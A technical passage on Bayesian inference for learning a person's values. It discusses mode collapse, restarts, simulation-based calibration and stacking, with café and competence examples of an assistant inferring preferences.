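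A simpler version of the same idea is to fit the mean-field approximation itself several times from different starting points. If two runs reach different answers with similar ELBOs, the posterior probably has two substantial modes. Practitioners often keep only the run with the highest ELBO, which discards this evidence. If the modes have the same shape and a 51:49 split, the ELBOs differ by only 0.04 nats, and the formula for c_k would recover the split after duplicate runs are merged.

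Restarts may still miss a mode. If each run has a 1% chance of reaching a particular mode, there is a 37% chance that all 100 runs miss it, and that mode might hold most of the posterior. When the atoms were at a high temperature, the modes found by 500 restarts held only about 3% as much probability as those found by 6,000.

Xu's check therefore warns of incomplete searches. It compares the number and total weight of the modes found using the full budget with those found using a quarter of it. Of 60 test runs, 16 passed without a warning, and 15 of those had an error below 0.01. But a mode that neither search finds can't trigger the warning. Xu proves that no method can rule out a missing mode after a finite number of evaluations at finite precision, because a narrow peak could always lie away from the points evaluated.

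### Checking against simulated people

Simulation-based calibration tests an inference method on data with a known answer. The developer draws a reward function from the prior, simulates a person's choices under it, fits the approximation, and finds where the true value ranks among samples from the fit. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) explains that if the computation is correct, every rank should be equally common over many repetitions.

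Mode collapse disturbs this pattern. In the café example, suppose the fit settles on coffee or pastries at random. In about a quarter of simulations, it settles on coffee when the visitor prefers pastries. The true reward for coffee then tends to rank below nearly all the samples, so the lowest ranks become far too common.

Each test covers only one quantity, so the choice of quantity matters. The café approximation that treats the two rewards as independent gave intervals with the right coverage, and it would also pass a separate test for each reward, but it would fail a test of the larger of the two. For an assistant, the most useful quantity to test is the difference in reward between the actions available to it.

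The procedure requires many fits. Because it averages over simulated people, a collapse that affects only a few kinds of user may be hard to detect. It also tests only whether the computation is accurate, not whether the model of human choice is right.

For small problems, a long sampling run can serve as the reference, as ValueWalk did for AVRIL and QVIRL, but only if the run moves between modes. Starting several chains near different known modes is a basic precaution. If the chains stay where they started, their combined samples show the shape of each mode but not how much probability it holds.

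### Combining separate runs

Yao and colleagues propose stacking as a way to use runs that have settled on different modes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the inference many times from widely scattered starting points.
2. Optionally, group the runs that found the same region.
3. Estimate how well each group predicts every observation when that observation is left out of the data.
4. Choose weights that make the combined prediction of the left-out observations as good as possible, and add more runs if that prediction is still improving.

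The runs can use MCMC, variational inference or the Laplace approximation. Importance sampling provides the leave-one-out predictions without refitting, so little extra computation is needed after the initial runs.

Stacking weights measure predictive value, not posterior probability. In one example, half of the data came from a distribution centred at 10 and half from one centred at −10, but the model allowed only one centre. With 100 observations, the exact posterior put almost all its probability on the positive centre. Stacking gave that centre a weight of 0.52 and predicted the data much better. If the data were choices from two groups of people, the stacking weights would describe the population sensibly, but they wouldn't represent uncertainty about one person.

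Stacking works worst when rival hypotheses predict the same behaviour, which is the ambiguity that matters most in value learning. The coffee and pastry explanations predict the café visits equally well, so every pair of weights gives the same combined prediction. Yao and colleagues add a weak prior that favours equal weights when runs have equal effective sample sizes. This happens to give the correct 50:50 split for the café, but it would also give 50:50 in the competence example, where the designer's prior made positive competence nine times as probable as negative.

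The stopping rule can also make the procedure miss a mode that matters. Yao and colleagues see no need to find every mode that makes the same predictions, which is reasonable when prediction is the goal. In the café, a single run that finds the coffee explanation predicts the visits as well as any combination of runs. The procedure could therefore stop before finding the pastry explanation, even though an assistant sent to buy the visitor's breakfast would need both.
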